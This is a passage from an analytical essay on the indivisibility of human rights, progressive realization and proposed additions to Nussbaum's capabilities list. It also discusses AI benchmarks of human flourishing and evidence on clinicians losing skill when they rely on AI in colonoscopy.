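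### What governments have agreed to

The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a single list. States then argued over whether to turn it into one binding treaty or two, and in 1966 they adopted two. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as free speech and fair trials, while the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers food, housing, health, education and work. *Untangling the Indivisibility, Interdependency, and Interrelatedness of Human Rights* (Whelan, 2008) traces the word "indivisible" to this dispute, in which opponents of the split used it to defend the unity of the original list.

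The best-known use of "indivisible" is in the World Conference on Human Rights' *Vienna Declaration* (1993): "All human rights are universal, indivisible and interdependent and interrelated." The declaration adds that the international community must treat these rights "on the same footing, and with the same emphasis". States adopted it by consensus, but it is a political declaration and doesn't bind them as a treaty would.

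Article 2(1) of the economic and social Covenant requires each state that has ratified it to take steps, "to the maximum of its available resources", toward fulfilling all the rights completely over time. Lawyers call this *progressive realization*. Whelan quotes a commentator who complained that "maximum" stands for idealism, while "available" gives the state wiggle room. The Covenant on civil and political rights has no such clause, so states must respect those rights immediately. The two sets of rights can be equally important even though they have different deadlines.

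### Three meanings of "indivisible"

McAuliffe (2025) writes in *The Principle of Indivisibility in an Era of Global Democratic Decline* that indivisibility has no single legal definition. His summary of how lawyers use the word combines three distinct claims.

- *Mutual dependence:* people can't fully enjoy one right without the others.
- *No trading:* a government may not improve one right at the expense of another.
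- *Equal rank:* no right comes ahead of the rest in principle.

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. At a conference in Tehran in 1968, states declared that civil and political rights could not be fully realized without economic, social and cultural rights. This makes the first group of rights depend on the second, but Whelan reads it as giving economic and social rights priority rather than equal rank.

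Equal rank is hard to accept if it means every right is equally urgent in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* notes that when the right to life conflicts with the right to privacy, the right to life generally prevails. Equal rank is more plausible as a claim about whole categories of rights. On that reading, a government can't dismiss housing and health as second-class rights.

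A complete ban on trading one capability for another would be stricter than Nussbaum's rule, which lets a government move money from a capability that everyone has in abundance to one that some people lack.

Of the three claims, only mutual dependence affects how often we should expect a society to secure every right on the list. Suppose that rights A and B are each indispensable to the other. Exactly the same societies then secure both, so

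P(A and B) = P(A) = P(B).

If this were true of every pair among ten rights, and 90% of societies secured each one, then 90% would secure all ten, compared with 35% if the rights were independent. Adding another right of the same kind would not exclude any more societies. If the ten rights instead formed five such pairs, each independent of the others, 59% of societies (0.9⁵) would secure all ten.

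Dependence can also run in one direction. Suppose A requires B but B doesn't require A. Adding B to a list that already contains A excludes no further societies, but adding A to a list that contains only B may exclude some.

### How strongly rights support one another

Whether this happens in practice depends on many relationships between rights. In *Rethinking Indivisibility* (2008), the philosopher James Nickel calculated that 40 rights have 1,560 possible links in which one right might support another (40 × 39, counting each direction separately).

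Nickel (2021), in *Linkage Arguments For and Against Rights*, distinguishes indispensable support between rights from merely useful support. He thinks fair trials are indispensable to free speech, because without them a government could jail its critics. Free schooling does a lot to help people take part in politics, but he isn't sure it is indispensable. Other links are weak; McAuliffe cites Nickel's observation that freedom of religion does little for fair trials.

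How much one right supports another also depends on how well the government has implemented the supporting right. Nickel imagines a country that introduces a right to school meals for poor children. At first, only some schools serve meals, on some days and in small portions, so the programme does little for education. Once most poor children are eating properly, it helps significantly. When they all are, more spending on meals doesn't improve their education further. Nickel concludes that arguments from one right to another are much weaker in countries that generally protect rights poorly. He adds that a right implemented at a low level also needs less support from other rights.

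Lower thresholds are easier to meet, but if Nickel is right, rights also support one another less at low levels. So the lower the thresholds are, the less we can count on mutual support to make a society that meets one more likely to meet the rest. Other causes, such as competent government, could still make a society that secures one right more likely to secure others.

Realizing one right can also make another harder to realize. Lessons about nutrition and hygiene improve children's health, but schools and hospitals are expensive and compete for the same public money. Nickel thinks it can be hard to tell whether rights support each other more than they conflict.

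The philosopher Pablo Gilabert objected to Nickel's definition of "indivisible", suggesting that two rights are indivisible if they are highly useful to each other. In his reply, *Indivisibility and Linkage Arguments*, Nickel insists that each must be indispensable to the other. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects the joint pass rate. If the rights are indispensable to each other, the joint pass rate equals the rate for a single right. If they are only useful to each other, it is higher than it would be if they were independent, but the size of the increase has to be measured.

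Gilabert and Jesse Tomalty's stronger point, which Nickel accepts, is that if one right provides little support for another only because a government has neglected it, that is a reason to implement it better. For example, if a country's school meals do nothing for education, that doesn't show that hungry children can learn. Still, anyone predicting how often societies will secure both rights has to consider how well governments are likely to implement them.

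Some philosophers avoid the issue by treating indivisibility as a relation between commitments, where consistency requires anyone who accepts one human right to accept the others. Evidence that the rights only weakly support one another can't refute this view, but the view also gives us no reason to expect societies to secure the rights together.

The statistical evidence is mixed. *The Indivisibility of Human Rights* applies Granger tests, which check whether past values of one score help to predict later values of another, to country scores for five economic and social rights. Some of these rights reinforced each other. The pattern was stronger in low-income countries and seemed to level off where compliance was highest. The study also found important one-way relationships between this group of rights and civil and political rights, but no widespread mutual support.

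The stronger pattern in poor countries may not contradict Nickel, although it seems to. A low-income country can implement its rights well for its means, and his school meals example would lead us to expect the levelling off. A Granger test also can't rule out a common cause, such as a new government that improves schools first and clinics later.

McAuliffe gives a more direct reason to doubt that social rights always depend on political ones. China, Vietnam and Oman have provided social rights without democracy. A defender of mutual dependence could reply that people don't *fully* enjoy a right to health care if they can't protest when the government closes their clinic. That is a fair point, but a defender who makes it accepts that a country can reach a decent level of health care without political freedom. McAuliffe also reports that more democratic states do better on an index of economic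 and social rights, so the two kinds of right may still tend to go together.

### Keeping the goals and extending the deadline

If the Covenant required every state to fulfil all its economic and social rights at once, many would be in breach from the day they joined, but letting them wait forever would amount to requiring nothing. *General comment No. 3* (1990), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is an attempt to avoid both results. The Committee is the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, and its interpretations carry weight but don't bind states the way the treaty does.

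According to the Committee, some duties apply from the start. States must not discriminate, and within a reasonably short time they must begin taking deliberate, concrete steps towards full realization. They also have a *minimum core obligation* to ensure at least the essential level of every right. If any significant number of people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the Committee presumes that the state is failing in its duties. The state can rebut this presumption by showing that it has made every effort to use all its resources to meet these minimums first.

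The phrase "significant number" makes this core easier to satisfy than a literal reading of Nussbaum's rule, under which a state fails if even one person is hungry. The defence based on resources makes it easier still. In 1997, legal experts meeting in Maastricht took the stricter view that core obligations apply whatever resources a country has. On their view, a state that can't feed everyone is in breach even if it is doing all it can.

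The Committee also restricts backward steps. A government that deliberately reduces its protection of a right must fully justify doing so by reference to all the rights in the Covenant and the full use of its available resources. Lawyers now treat this as a general doctrine of "non-retrogression", although *Unwinding Retrogression* points out that it grew out of a single sentence. The wording seems to allow some trade-offs between rights. A government might justify closing a few clinics during a famine to buy food, but it could hardly justify closing them to build a stadium.

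We can express these duties in the notation used earlier. Let x(j,s) be a state's achievement on right j in year s, t(j) the full goal and c(j) the minimum core. Let b(j,R) be the level that a state with resources R could reach if it did its best on the whole list. Then, roughly,

- x(j,s) ≥ c(j), unless the state can prove that it can't afford this;
- x(j,s) ≥ b(j,R), so that the state does what its resources allow;
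- x(j,s+1) ≥ x(j,s), unless it has an adequate justification for going backwards.

The Committee doesn't use this notation, and it would judge a state's efforts as well as its results. The next table applies the first two conditions to four imagined states, for a right with a core of 3 and a full goal of 8.

| State | Level its resources allow | Actual level | Reaches the full goal? | Complies for now? |
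|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor | 2 | 2 | No | Yes, if it can prove its case |
| Poor | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Middle-income | 7 | 5 | No | No |
| Rich | 8 | 7 | No | No |

The rich state provides much more than the poor one but is in breach because it could do better. All four have the same goal, so the Committee has made the standard easier to meet without lowering what states must eventually provide.

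This kind of leniency shrinks as a society grows richer. Once a state has the resources to reach t(j) for every right, b(j,R) equals t(j) and the state must meet the whole list immediately. The Committee judges states, not whole futures, but if its approach were extended to futures, it would excuse poor ones more readily than rich ones. If advanced AI made every society wealthy enough to fulfil all the rights, no society could blame a lack of resources for missing one, and the standard would be as strict as it would be without progressive realization.

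The rule against going backwards can be strict even for poor states. If ten rights are each checked once a year, a government has a hundred chances to break the rule in a decade. If the chance of going backwards on a right is 1% each year, and these failures are independent, only about 37% of governments would get through the decade without one. But the Committee objects only to deliberate backward steps that lack a good justification. If the chance of such a step is 0.1% per right each year, about 90% of governments would avoid them.

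### A court that declined to define the core

Deciding where the core ends is difficult. *The Minimum Core of Economic and Social Rights* (Young, 2008) has the subtitle "A Concept in Search of Content". South Africa's Constitutional Court had to consider the problem in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000). Irene Grootboom was one of about 900 people who had left a squalid settlement near Cape Town and built shacks on private land that the authorities had set aside for low-cost housing. After officials evicted them and destroyed the shacks, they took shelter on a sports field. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right of access to adequate housing and requires the state to realize that right progressively within its available resources.

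The Court considered the Committee's idea of a minimum core but declined to define one for housing. It said that it didn't have enough information and that people's needs differ, since some need land, some need a house and others need financial help. It instead asked whether the government's housing programme was reasonable, and ruled it unreasonable because it provided no relief for people who had nowhere to live, even though it was building houses for the longer term.

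The judgment protects the people for whom the Committee devised the minimum core, but it does so by testing whether the government's plans are reasonable. A court using this test doesn't have to pick an arbitrary threshold, and it can examine the plans as a whole. But a homeless person can't tell in advance what the government owes her. Grootboom won a ruling that the housing programme was inadequate, but it didn't give her a right to a house on demand, and she was still living in a shack when she died in 2008.

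The same court kept to this approach in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009). Residents of Soweto asked for 50 litres of free water per person per day, but the Court refused to fix an amount and accepted the city's policy, which was based on 25 litres. India's Supreme Court, by contrast, set numerical guidelines for the calories and protein in school meals. A social right can be understood as a numerical minimum or as a general duty to act reasonably, so neither court had to take the approach it did.

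### Measuring performance against capacity

Applying progressive realization requires an estimate of what each country could achieve. The Social and Economic Rights Fulfilment (SERF) Index does this for education, health, housing, food and work. The data in *The Indivisibility of Human Rights* cover 221 countries and territories from 2007 to 2017.

For each right, the index uses an "achievement possibilities frontier", a curve showing the estimated best result a country can achieve at each level of income per person. The curve is based on the best results that countries have actually had. A country on the frontier gets the highest score, and countries further below it get lower scores.

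In a simplified example with invented figures, 70% of children in a poor country attend secondary school, and the frontier for its income is 75%. In a rich country, 90% attend and the frontier is 100%. If the score is the actual result divided by the frontier, the poor country gets 93 out of 100 and the rich one gets 90. The poor country scores higher because it comes closer to what its income allows, even though 30% of its children do not attend secondary school.

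A high score is therefore evidence of effort, not success. Even that evidence may be weak, because if every country at some income level neglects housing, the frontier for housing will be too low. Income per person is also an incomplete measure of resources. The Committee counts international assistance among a state's available resources, so a poor country with generous donors might be able to do more than its income suggests.

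A combined score is an average, so success on the other rights can offset a failure on one. A government that took indivisibility seriously would therefore look at the five scores separately.

### Rights to a fair process

The SERF Index measures what people have, but some human rights are about how others treat them. Sen argues that capabilities can't fully account for these rights. He imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay home, they take away an opportunity. If they order her to go out, she does what she had already chosen, but they still violate her freedom. A court that sentences someone without a proper trial also violates his rights, even if a fair trial would have produced the same sentence.

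Sen grants that the order to go out may also reduce Natasha's opportunities, since having a choice is valuable in itself, but he thinks the main wrong is in the process. He concludes that human rights and capabilities go well together as long as nobody tries to reduce one to the other. Nussbaum could answer that her list already protects some fair procedures, and she could add a capability to have one's case heard fairly. That would cover trials, but not every unfair procedure takes away an opportunity. For example, a ruler who correctly guessed what everyone would choose, and then ordered them to do it, might leave their lives much the same and still treat them wrongly.

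Progressive realization is a poor fit for rights such as the right to a fair trial. A government can reasonably plan to enrol more children in school each year, but it can't excuse a sham trial by promising to hold fewer next year. It may need time and money to train judges, but a prisoner facing trial now is already entitled to a fair one.

Adding fair process to a list of capabilities needn't make the list much harder to satisfy. Nussbaum already requires freedom of expression. If Nickel is right that free speech can't survive without fair trials, any society that fully protects free speech will also have a reasonably fair system of criminal justice. The extra requirement would then exclude few societies that met the original ones.

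## Proposals to add digital, epistemic and mental-freedom capabilities

Other proposed additions to Nussbaum's list respond to technology that was rare or didn't exist when she drew up the list in the 1990s. They would entitle people to digital access, control over their data, a part in producing and judging knowledge, and freedom from interference with their minds. An addition makes the standard harder to meet only if it requires something the ten existing headings don't.

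### A test of novelty

One way to test a proposed capability is to imagine a future in which everyone has all ten central capabilities but lacks the proposed one. If that future is impossible because anyone who lacks the proposed capability also falls below the threshold for one of the ten, the proposed capability is a *specification* of the existing one. If the future is possible but its people reach the same ends another way, the proposed capability is a *means*. It is a new *end* only if people in that future would still lack something their society owes them.

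Nussbaum doesn't use this test, and the people who propose additions don't apply them to whole futures. But suppose someone did, and 40 out of 100 possible futures met all ten thresholds. The table gives invented figures for three additions.

| Proposed addition | Kind | How many of the 40 lack it | How many pass if we list it separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altering of people's thoughts without consent | Specification | 0 | 40 |
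| Internet access | Means | 4 | 36 |
| A real chance to contribute to shared knowledge | New end | 10 | 30 |

The first addition excludes no futures, because any future that allows such interference already fails on practical reason. Listing internet access excludes four futures whose people learn, vote and keep in touch through some other technology. Excluding them is a mistake, because these people already have everything internet access was meant to provide. The third addition excludes ten otherwise acceptable futures, and it is the only one that narrows the set for a good reason.

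A specification can still make the standard stricter in practice. If a court decides that freedom of thought forbids employers from scanning their workers' brains, some countries that used to pass will fail. The court has in effect raised a threshold if the old item's wording was open, but if the item already clearly implied the ban, those countries had been wrongly counted as passing.

### Digital access, skill and control over data

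The philosopher Merten Reglitz argues that free internet access should be a human right, mainly because people without it can no longer exercise other rights effectively, such as free speech. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, argued in 2012 that technology enables rights but isn't a right itself. For example, a person might once have needed a horse to earn a living, but the horse mattered only as a means of doing so.

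Both men treat internet access mainly as a means, but they disagree about whether an important means deserves its own entry. The test suggests it doesn't. As long as people need the internet to take part in politics, a society that leaves them offline already fails on political control, so a separate entry changes nothing. Once another technology lets people take part equally well, the entry wrongly excludes societies that use it instead.

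Access can still be urgent. UNDP's *A matter of choice* (2025), that year's Human Development Report, describes live captioning and software that turns sign language into speech or text. A deaf student who needs captions to follow lectures lacks an adequate education without them, so the existing education threshold already requires her school to provide them. More people may also come to need digital tools. In UNDP's survey, about a fifth of respondents were using AI, and about two-thirds of those outside the most developed countries expected to use it for education, health or work within a year. If AI tools become as ordinary as cars, people without them could fall below thresholds they now meet, like the family without a car in Sen's example.

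Digital skill is also mostly a means to other ends. UNDP reports that the benefits of digital resources for learning critical thinking diminish with excessive use, as we would expect if critical thinking is the goal and the resources are only a means to it.

Control over personal data is harder to classify. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to "informational self-determination" in a 1983 case about the census. It reasoned that people who don't know what others have recorded about them may stop attending meetings or joining groups. On that argument, control over data protects political freedom. Nussbaum's full wording of "control over one's environment" also includes freedom from unwarranted search, and secretly copying a woman's messages is a search just as opening her desk is. Most of the proposal therefore specifies an item already on the list in more detail.

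### Contributing to knowledge and judging it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* credits the philosopher Miranda Fricker with the first explicit account, published in 2007, of how prejudice can wrong people as knowers. In one kind of case, a jury disbelieves a truthful witness because he is black. In another, a woman can't explain what her employer is doing to her because her society has no concept of sexual harassment.

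Fricker (2015) argues in *Epistemic Contribution as a Central Human Capability* that people need to be able to contribute to their community's shared knowledge and understanding. A person who only receives information misses part of a good human life, even if the information is excellent.

Nussbaum's list already covers some of what she wants. If officials ignore a woman's evidence because of her sex, her society falls below the threshold for affiliation, which includes protection from discrimination. But suppose that AI systems answer every question better than people do, so nobody asks anyone else. Everyone is well educated, free to speak and safe from prejudice, so the society might meet all ten thresholds. Yet something still seems to be missing, because nothing anyone says affects what others believe.

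It is less clear that society owes these people a remedy, since nobody has treated them with contempt. Their claim is strongest when the subject is their own lives, because a government that makes laws for them without hearing from them misses what only they can tell it. But being heard in this way is close to the political participation Nussbaum already requires. Epistemic contribution is the best candidate for a new end among these proposals, but only if it covers more than politics and prejudice.

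*Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* argues that Fricker arbitrarily restricts the scope of epistemic justice, and proposes guaranteeing everyone the opportunity for "minimal epistemic agency". Because this is a threshold, it would fit easily into Nussbaum's theory. But the lower the threshold is, the more likely an adequate education already meets it, and the less the new item adds to Nussbaum's list.

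*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots support or undermine their users' wellbeing. It treats guiding a student towards her own solution as beneficial, and doing the task for her without teaching her anything as harmful. UNDP reports that critical thinking makes students less prone to extreme trust or distrust of online content. Both concern a skill that "senses, imagination and thought" already covers, because an adequate education has always included learning whom to believe, though this now takes more teaching.

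### Cognitive liberty

Neurotechnology is equipment that records or alters activity in the nervous system, from consumer headsets to brain implants. In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights to deal with it:

- *cognitive liberty*, the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it;
- *mental privacy*, which protects information about a person's brain from unauthorised access;
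- *mental integrity*, which protects people from harmful manipulation of their brain activity;
- *psychological continuity*, which protects their sense of who they are from changes they haven't agreed to.

Nita Farahany, a law professor, uses "cognitive liberty" more broadly. Her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain* defines it as self-determination over our brains and mental experiences. She would secure it largely by updating the existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought and self-determination, so her proposal is a specification in the terms used here.

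In 2021, Chile amended the article of its constitution that already protected physical and mental integrity. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect that integrity, and requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete data that one of its headsets had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment.

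Member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, Farahany co-chaired the expert group that developed it, and the group drew on more than 8,000 contributions. UN News (2025) explains the recommendation's principle of freedom of thought as ensuring that people keep control over their mind and body. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* describes the recommendation as setting out how to honour fundamental human rights from a device's design to its disposal, which again suggests that it applies existing rights to new devices.

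Most of these protections are specifications of Nussbaum's list too. If a government alters someone's thoughts by force, she can't form her own idea of a good life, so she lacks practical reason. Mental privacy is the hardest case. Suppose a company secretly reads commuters' brain activity but never uses the data or tells anyone. The commuters think, plan and vote as they would have anyway. Anyone who believes the company wronged the commuters can argue that this was an unwarranted search, and that the inside of a person's head deserves at least as much protection as her house. That seems a natural reading of Nussbaum's item on unwarranted search, so even mental privacy probably doesn't need its own heading.

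### Judging AI by what people can do

In its 2025 report, UNDP judged AI by whether it gives people more choices and freedoms, but set no minimum levels. It recommended using AI to complement workers instead of replacing them, designing it with people's opportunities in mind, and investing in the capabilities people need to benefit from it. It also called for new benchmarks of AI's potential to advance human development.

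The next edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), is about people and nature. It finds that the global Human Development Index rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. It also introduces a Nature Relationship Index for 152 countries and territories. According to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026), this index assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. It is close to Nussbaum's item on other species, which the Human Development Index leaves out. Countries with low and very high human development have almost the same average score, 0.62 and 0.61, and those in the middle score lowest. A country can therefore do well on health, education and income but poorly on nature, so a minimum for nature could exclude many countries that meet the other standards.

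*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari 2023) applies the threshold rule to AI more directly. Its model starts from the combinations of functionings open to a person, each of which is a possible life. An AI system's effect on her is permissible only if it leaves her at least one possible life in which she reaches the minimum for all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities. This is the joint reading of the threshold rule, applied to one person at a time.

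One of their examples is an older woman whose children install a surveillance device in her home. Suppose that the device also locks the front door whenever it predicts a fall, and that every threshold is 5. The scores are invented.

| Life open to her | Health | Affiliation | Freedom of movement | Meets every minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home without the device | 5 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| At home with the device | 9 | 6 | 4 | No |
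| In a care home | 8 | 6 | 3 | No |

The first row is her only acceptable life, and she loses it when her children install the device, leaving her with none. The device raises her total score from 18 to 19, but London and Heidari would still rule it out.

They add a second condition to protect people's own plans. If a CV-screening program keeps a man out of the only profession he cares about, he may still meet every threshold in another job, but he has lost the life he had most reason to want. A benefit counts as *meaningful* only if it improves someone's central capabilities or advances their own plans. The convenience of using a smart speaker instead of a phone, for example, usually does neither.

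The first condition does little for people who are already below a threshold, because their Q* is empty before the AI system arrives. London and Heidari say in a note that an interaction shouldn't impede these people further. Many people's protection depends on that note, given how many in the household surveys had at least one deprivation. They also let thresholds vary with a person's characteristics, so that someone with a profound disability can reach them, whereas Nussbaum insists on the same thresholds for everyone.

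### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) puts 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scores their answers on seven human goods: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The scores measure the quality of the answers, not what happens to people who follow them.

A model gets three scores on each dimension, for answering questions that have a correct answer, for giving advice on that dimension, and for taking the dimension into account when advising on other subjects. Language models judge the second and third. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimension scores. Hilliard and colleagues set a target of 90, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall but only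 43 on faith.

They chose the geometric mean so that strength in one area couldn't mask weakness in another, but it prevents this less than they suggest. The ordinary average of o3's seven scores is 73.4, less than two points above the geometric mean. A model that scored 100 on six dimensions and 50 on the seventh would get about 91 overall and meet the target.

Requiring 90 on every dimension would prevent this. Every model failed that test, and would have failed with a shorter list too, because none reached 90 on even one dimension. The effect of adding dimensions is clearer in the published scores with a lower bar of 60.

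| Dimensions on which a model must score at least 60 | Models that pass, out of 28 |
|---|---|
| Character, relationships, happiness, meaning and health | 8 |
| The same five and finances | 8 |
| The same six and faith | 0 |

Finances exclude nobody, because every model that clears the first five dimensions also gives sound financial advice. Faith excludes all eight.

Faith is also the dimension whose inclusion is most open to question. The benchmark builds on a measure by the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who regards a religious community as a pathway to flourishing and not as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith partly because Barna Group research found that people with an active church community tend to flourish in other ways, which is evidence that such a community is a means to flourishing. They also point out that communion with God is often central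 to what religious people mean by flourishing. That makes it an end for them, but hardly a minimum that everyone must reach.

A later version of the test shows how much depends on the wording of a requirement. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) report December 2025 scores for 20 models, with an average of 78 and a high of 85. The researchers had cut the test to 807 questions, and o3's score rose from 72 on the earlier version to 84 on this one, so these figures don't show how much models had improved.

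Skytland and colleagues then kept the questions but told the judges to apply Christian criteria. The average score fell to 61, and the average for faith from 79 to 48. For example, advice to forgive a friend for the sake of one's own healing scored well on the general criteria but badly on the Christian ones, which favoured an appeal to Scripture. The general criteria rely on common ground between traditions, as does Nussbaum's overlapping consensus. With a threshold of 60, the average model would pass on faith under the general criteria and fail under the Christian ones.

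### The case against a longer list

Critics of new rights worry that they dilute the old ones, which is a serious problem for a rule that averages scores. ImpactBench contains 809 metrics from 26 earlier benchmarks, and outside experts can propose more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided harm in 53.1%. If all 809 metrics counted equally, a model that failed completely on one of them, such as its response to a suicidal user, would lose about an eighth of a percentage point from its average score.

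If a society must meet every threshold on a list, one badly chosen addition can make it fail even if it does everything important well. A longer list dilutes this kind of standard only indirectly, by dividing the money and attention of the people who have to meet it.

Lists that name particular technologies also become outdated quickly. A right to a home telephone would have sounded sensible in 1990 but would now protect very little. Abstract wording avoids most of this problem. "Being able to communicate at a distance" would have covered the telephone, the internet and later technologies, and legislators could update the details without changing the list.

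The third objection is *rights inflation*, the tendency to call everything desirable a right until the word loses its force. Ienca and Andorno discuss it in their 2017 paper, using criteria from Nickel and the legal scholar Philip Alston. Nickel asks whether a proposed right protects something very important from a common and serious threat, and whether countries can afford it. Alston asks, among other things, whether it merely repeats existing law. A ban on forcibly altering people's thoughts does well on importance and cost, but it is debatable how common the threat is and whether the ban adds anything to the existing right to freedom of thought.

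The best argument for adding to the list is that the people who wrote it couldn't foresee every threat. For example, a rule against reading brain data was unnecessary before anyone could read it. Nussbaum calls her list open-ended, which suggests that new dangers can lead to changes.

A new threat can sometimes be addressed by clarifying an existing entitlement instead of adding an eleventh heading. Chile responded to neurotechnology by adding to an existing article of its constitution, and people there can now cite a sentence about brain activity in court. Such clarification is useful even if it adds nothing in theory, because judges may otherwise disagree about whether the old wording applies. Digital access, control over data and most of cognitive liberty could be handled the same way. A new heading makes sense only for something like epistemic contribution, and its supporters would first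 have to show that people who are healthy, educated, free and respected could still have a claim of justice to be listened to.

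## Whether capabilities are secure when AI systems supply them

Live captions can give a deaf student an adequate education this year, but she may fall below the threshold next year if the company that makes them closes. How secure her education is depends on how long the service lasts and what she can do without it. Adding digital access to a list of capabilities doesn't settle either question.

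### Being able to count on a capability

Vasanti's two loans were an earlier example of capability security. De-Shalit and Wolff call it "secure functionings", and in their reply to Nussbaum they add that people need to be free from worry about losing what they have.

Wolff gave Berges the example of people on temporary contracts. He thinks they are worse off than permanent staff on the same pay, even if they are never out of work. They may be anxious, spend money on insurance, or avoid one risk by taking a worse one. They also find it harder to plan. A man who needs a loan to pay for his wedding may have to put off marrying until he has a secure job. Wolff believes that being at risk is bad even for people who don't know about it, though he accepts that this is controversial.

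Nussbaum also holds that a government can't make its citizens secure by tricking them into feeling secure. A constitution that is hard to amend can help, but only if people have access to the courts and good reason to trust the judges.

None of these authors gives a formula, but we could say that a person is secure in capability j for the next H years if

P(x(j,s) ≥ t(j) in every year s up to H) ≥ c,

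where c is how certain she needs to be. Suppose c is 95% and H is five years. A capability with a 1% chance of being lost each year just qualifies, because the chance of keeping it for five years is 95.1%. But if she has ten such capabilities and the risks are independent, her chance of keeping them all for five years is only about 60%. She can therefore be secure in each capability without being secure in all of them together.

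### Prevention and repair

Small risks matter much more over longer periods. If a person has a 1% risk each year of losing a capability, and a lost capability never comes back, she has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of still having it after 50 years. Her chance of still having all ten capabilities is less than 1% (0.99⁵⁰⁰).

Most losses aren't permanent, however. People find new jobs, and governments restore services. If λ is the yearly chance of losing a capability and r is the yearly chance of regaining it once lost, then in the long run she has it for a share of the time equal to

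r / (r + λ).

With λ at 1% and r at 50%, that is 98%. The table gives the chances after 50 years for someone who starts with all ten capabilities.

| Yearly chance of losing each capability | Yearly chance of regaining it | Has a given capability | Has all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 78% | 8% |
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 39% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 82% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 99% | 91% |

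The long-run share depends only on the ratio of λ, the chance of losing a capability, to r, the chance of regaining it, so doubling r has the same effect on that share as halving λ. If lost capabilities are never regained, even halving λ leaves only an 8% chance of having all ten after 50 years.

Repair doesn't help meet a standard that forbids any interruption. Even in the fourth row, the chance of losing nothing for 50 years is 0.7%, and someone with all ten capabilities can expect to lose one about every ten years. Repair also can't reverse a death, and years of missed schooling are hard to make up. A sensible standard would prioritize preventing losses like these and allow brief interruptions in other capabilities.

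Nussbaum and Wolff apply the idea of security to people and policies. Extending it to whole futures would make fewer of them acceptable. How many fewer depends largely on whether people in those futures could recover from their losses.

### Doing more with the system and less without it

AI assistance can raise a person's combined capability while her own skill, the internal part of that capability, declines. Nussbaum notes that people usually acquire internal capabilities by using them and may lose them without opportunities to use them. A person with an AI system can still practise, but she may have much less reason to.

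Relying on help isn't a failure in itself. Nussbaum allows a guardian to supply part of the internal capability of someone with a cognitive disability, and an AI system might sometimes do the same. But the person's security then depends on the helper.

Suppose that an AI system works for a share A of the time, and that a person can manage without it on a share B of occasions. She then has the capability for a share

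A + (1 − A) × B

of the time. If she could manage on 95% of occasions before she had the system, and relying on it has reduced this to 60%, a system that works 98% of the time still gives her the capability 99.2% of the time. She is worse off than before only if the system works less than 87.5% of the time. A loss of skill can therefore be worth accepting if the system is reliable.

Direct evidence of such losses is scarce. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found it in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the AI was introduced, they used it on some days and worked without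 it on others.

In the three months after the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations without AI, down from 28.4% in the three months before. With the AI on, they found at least one in 25.3% of examinations, so the study provides no evidence that they did better with AI than they had before the change.

The comparison wasn't randomised, so something else could explain the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study didn't report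 how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

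| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that permanently gave up AI would eventually regain its old detection rate. A sudden outage would be worse, because its doctors, like those in Poland, would have been using AI until recently.

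### AI tutors

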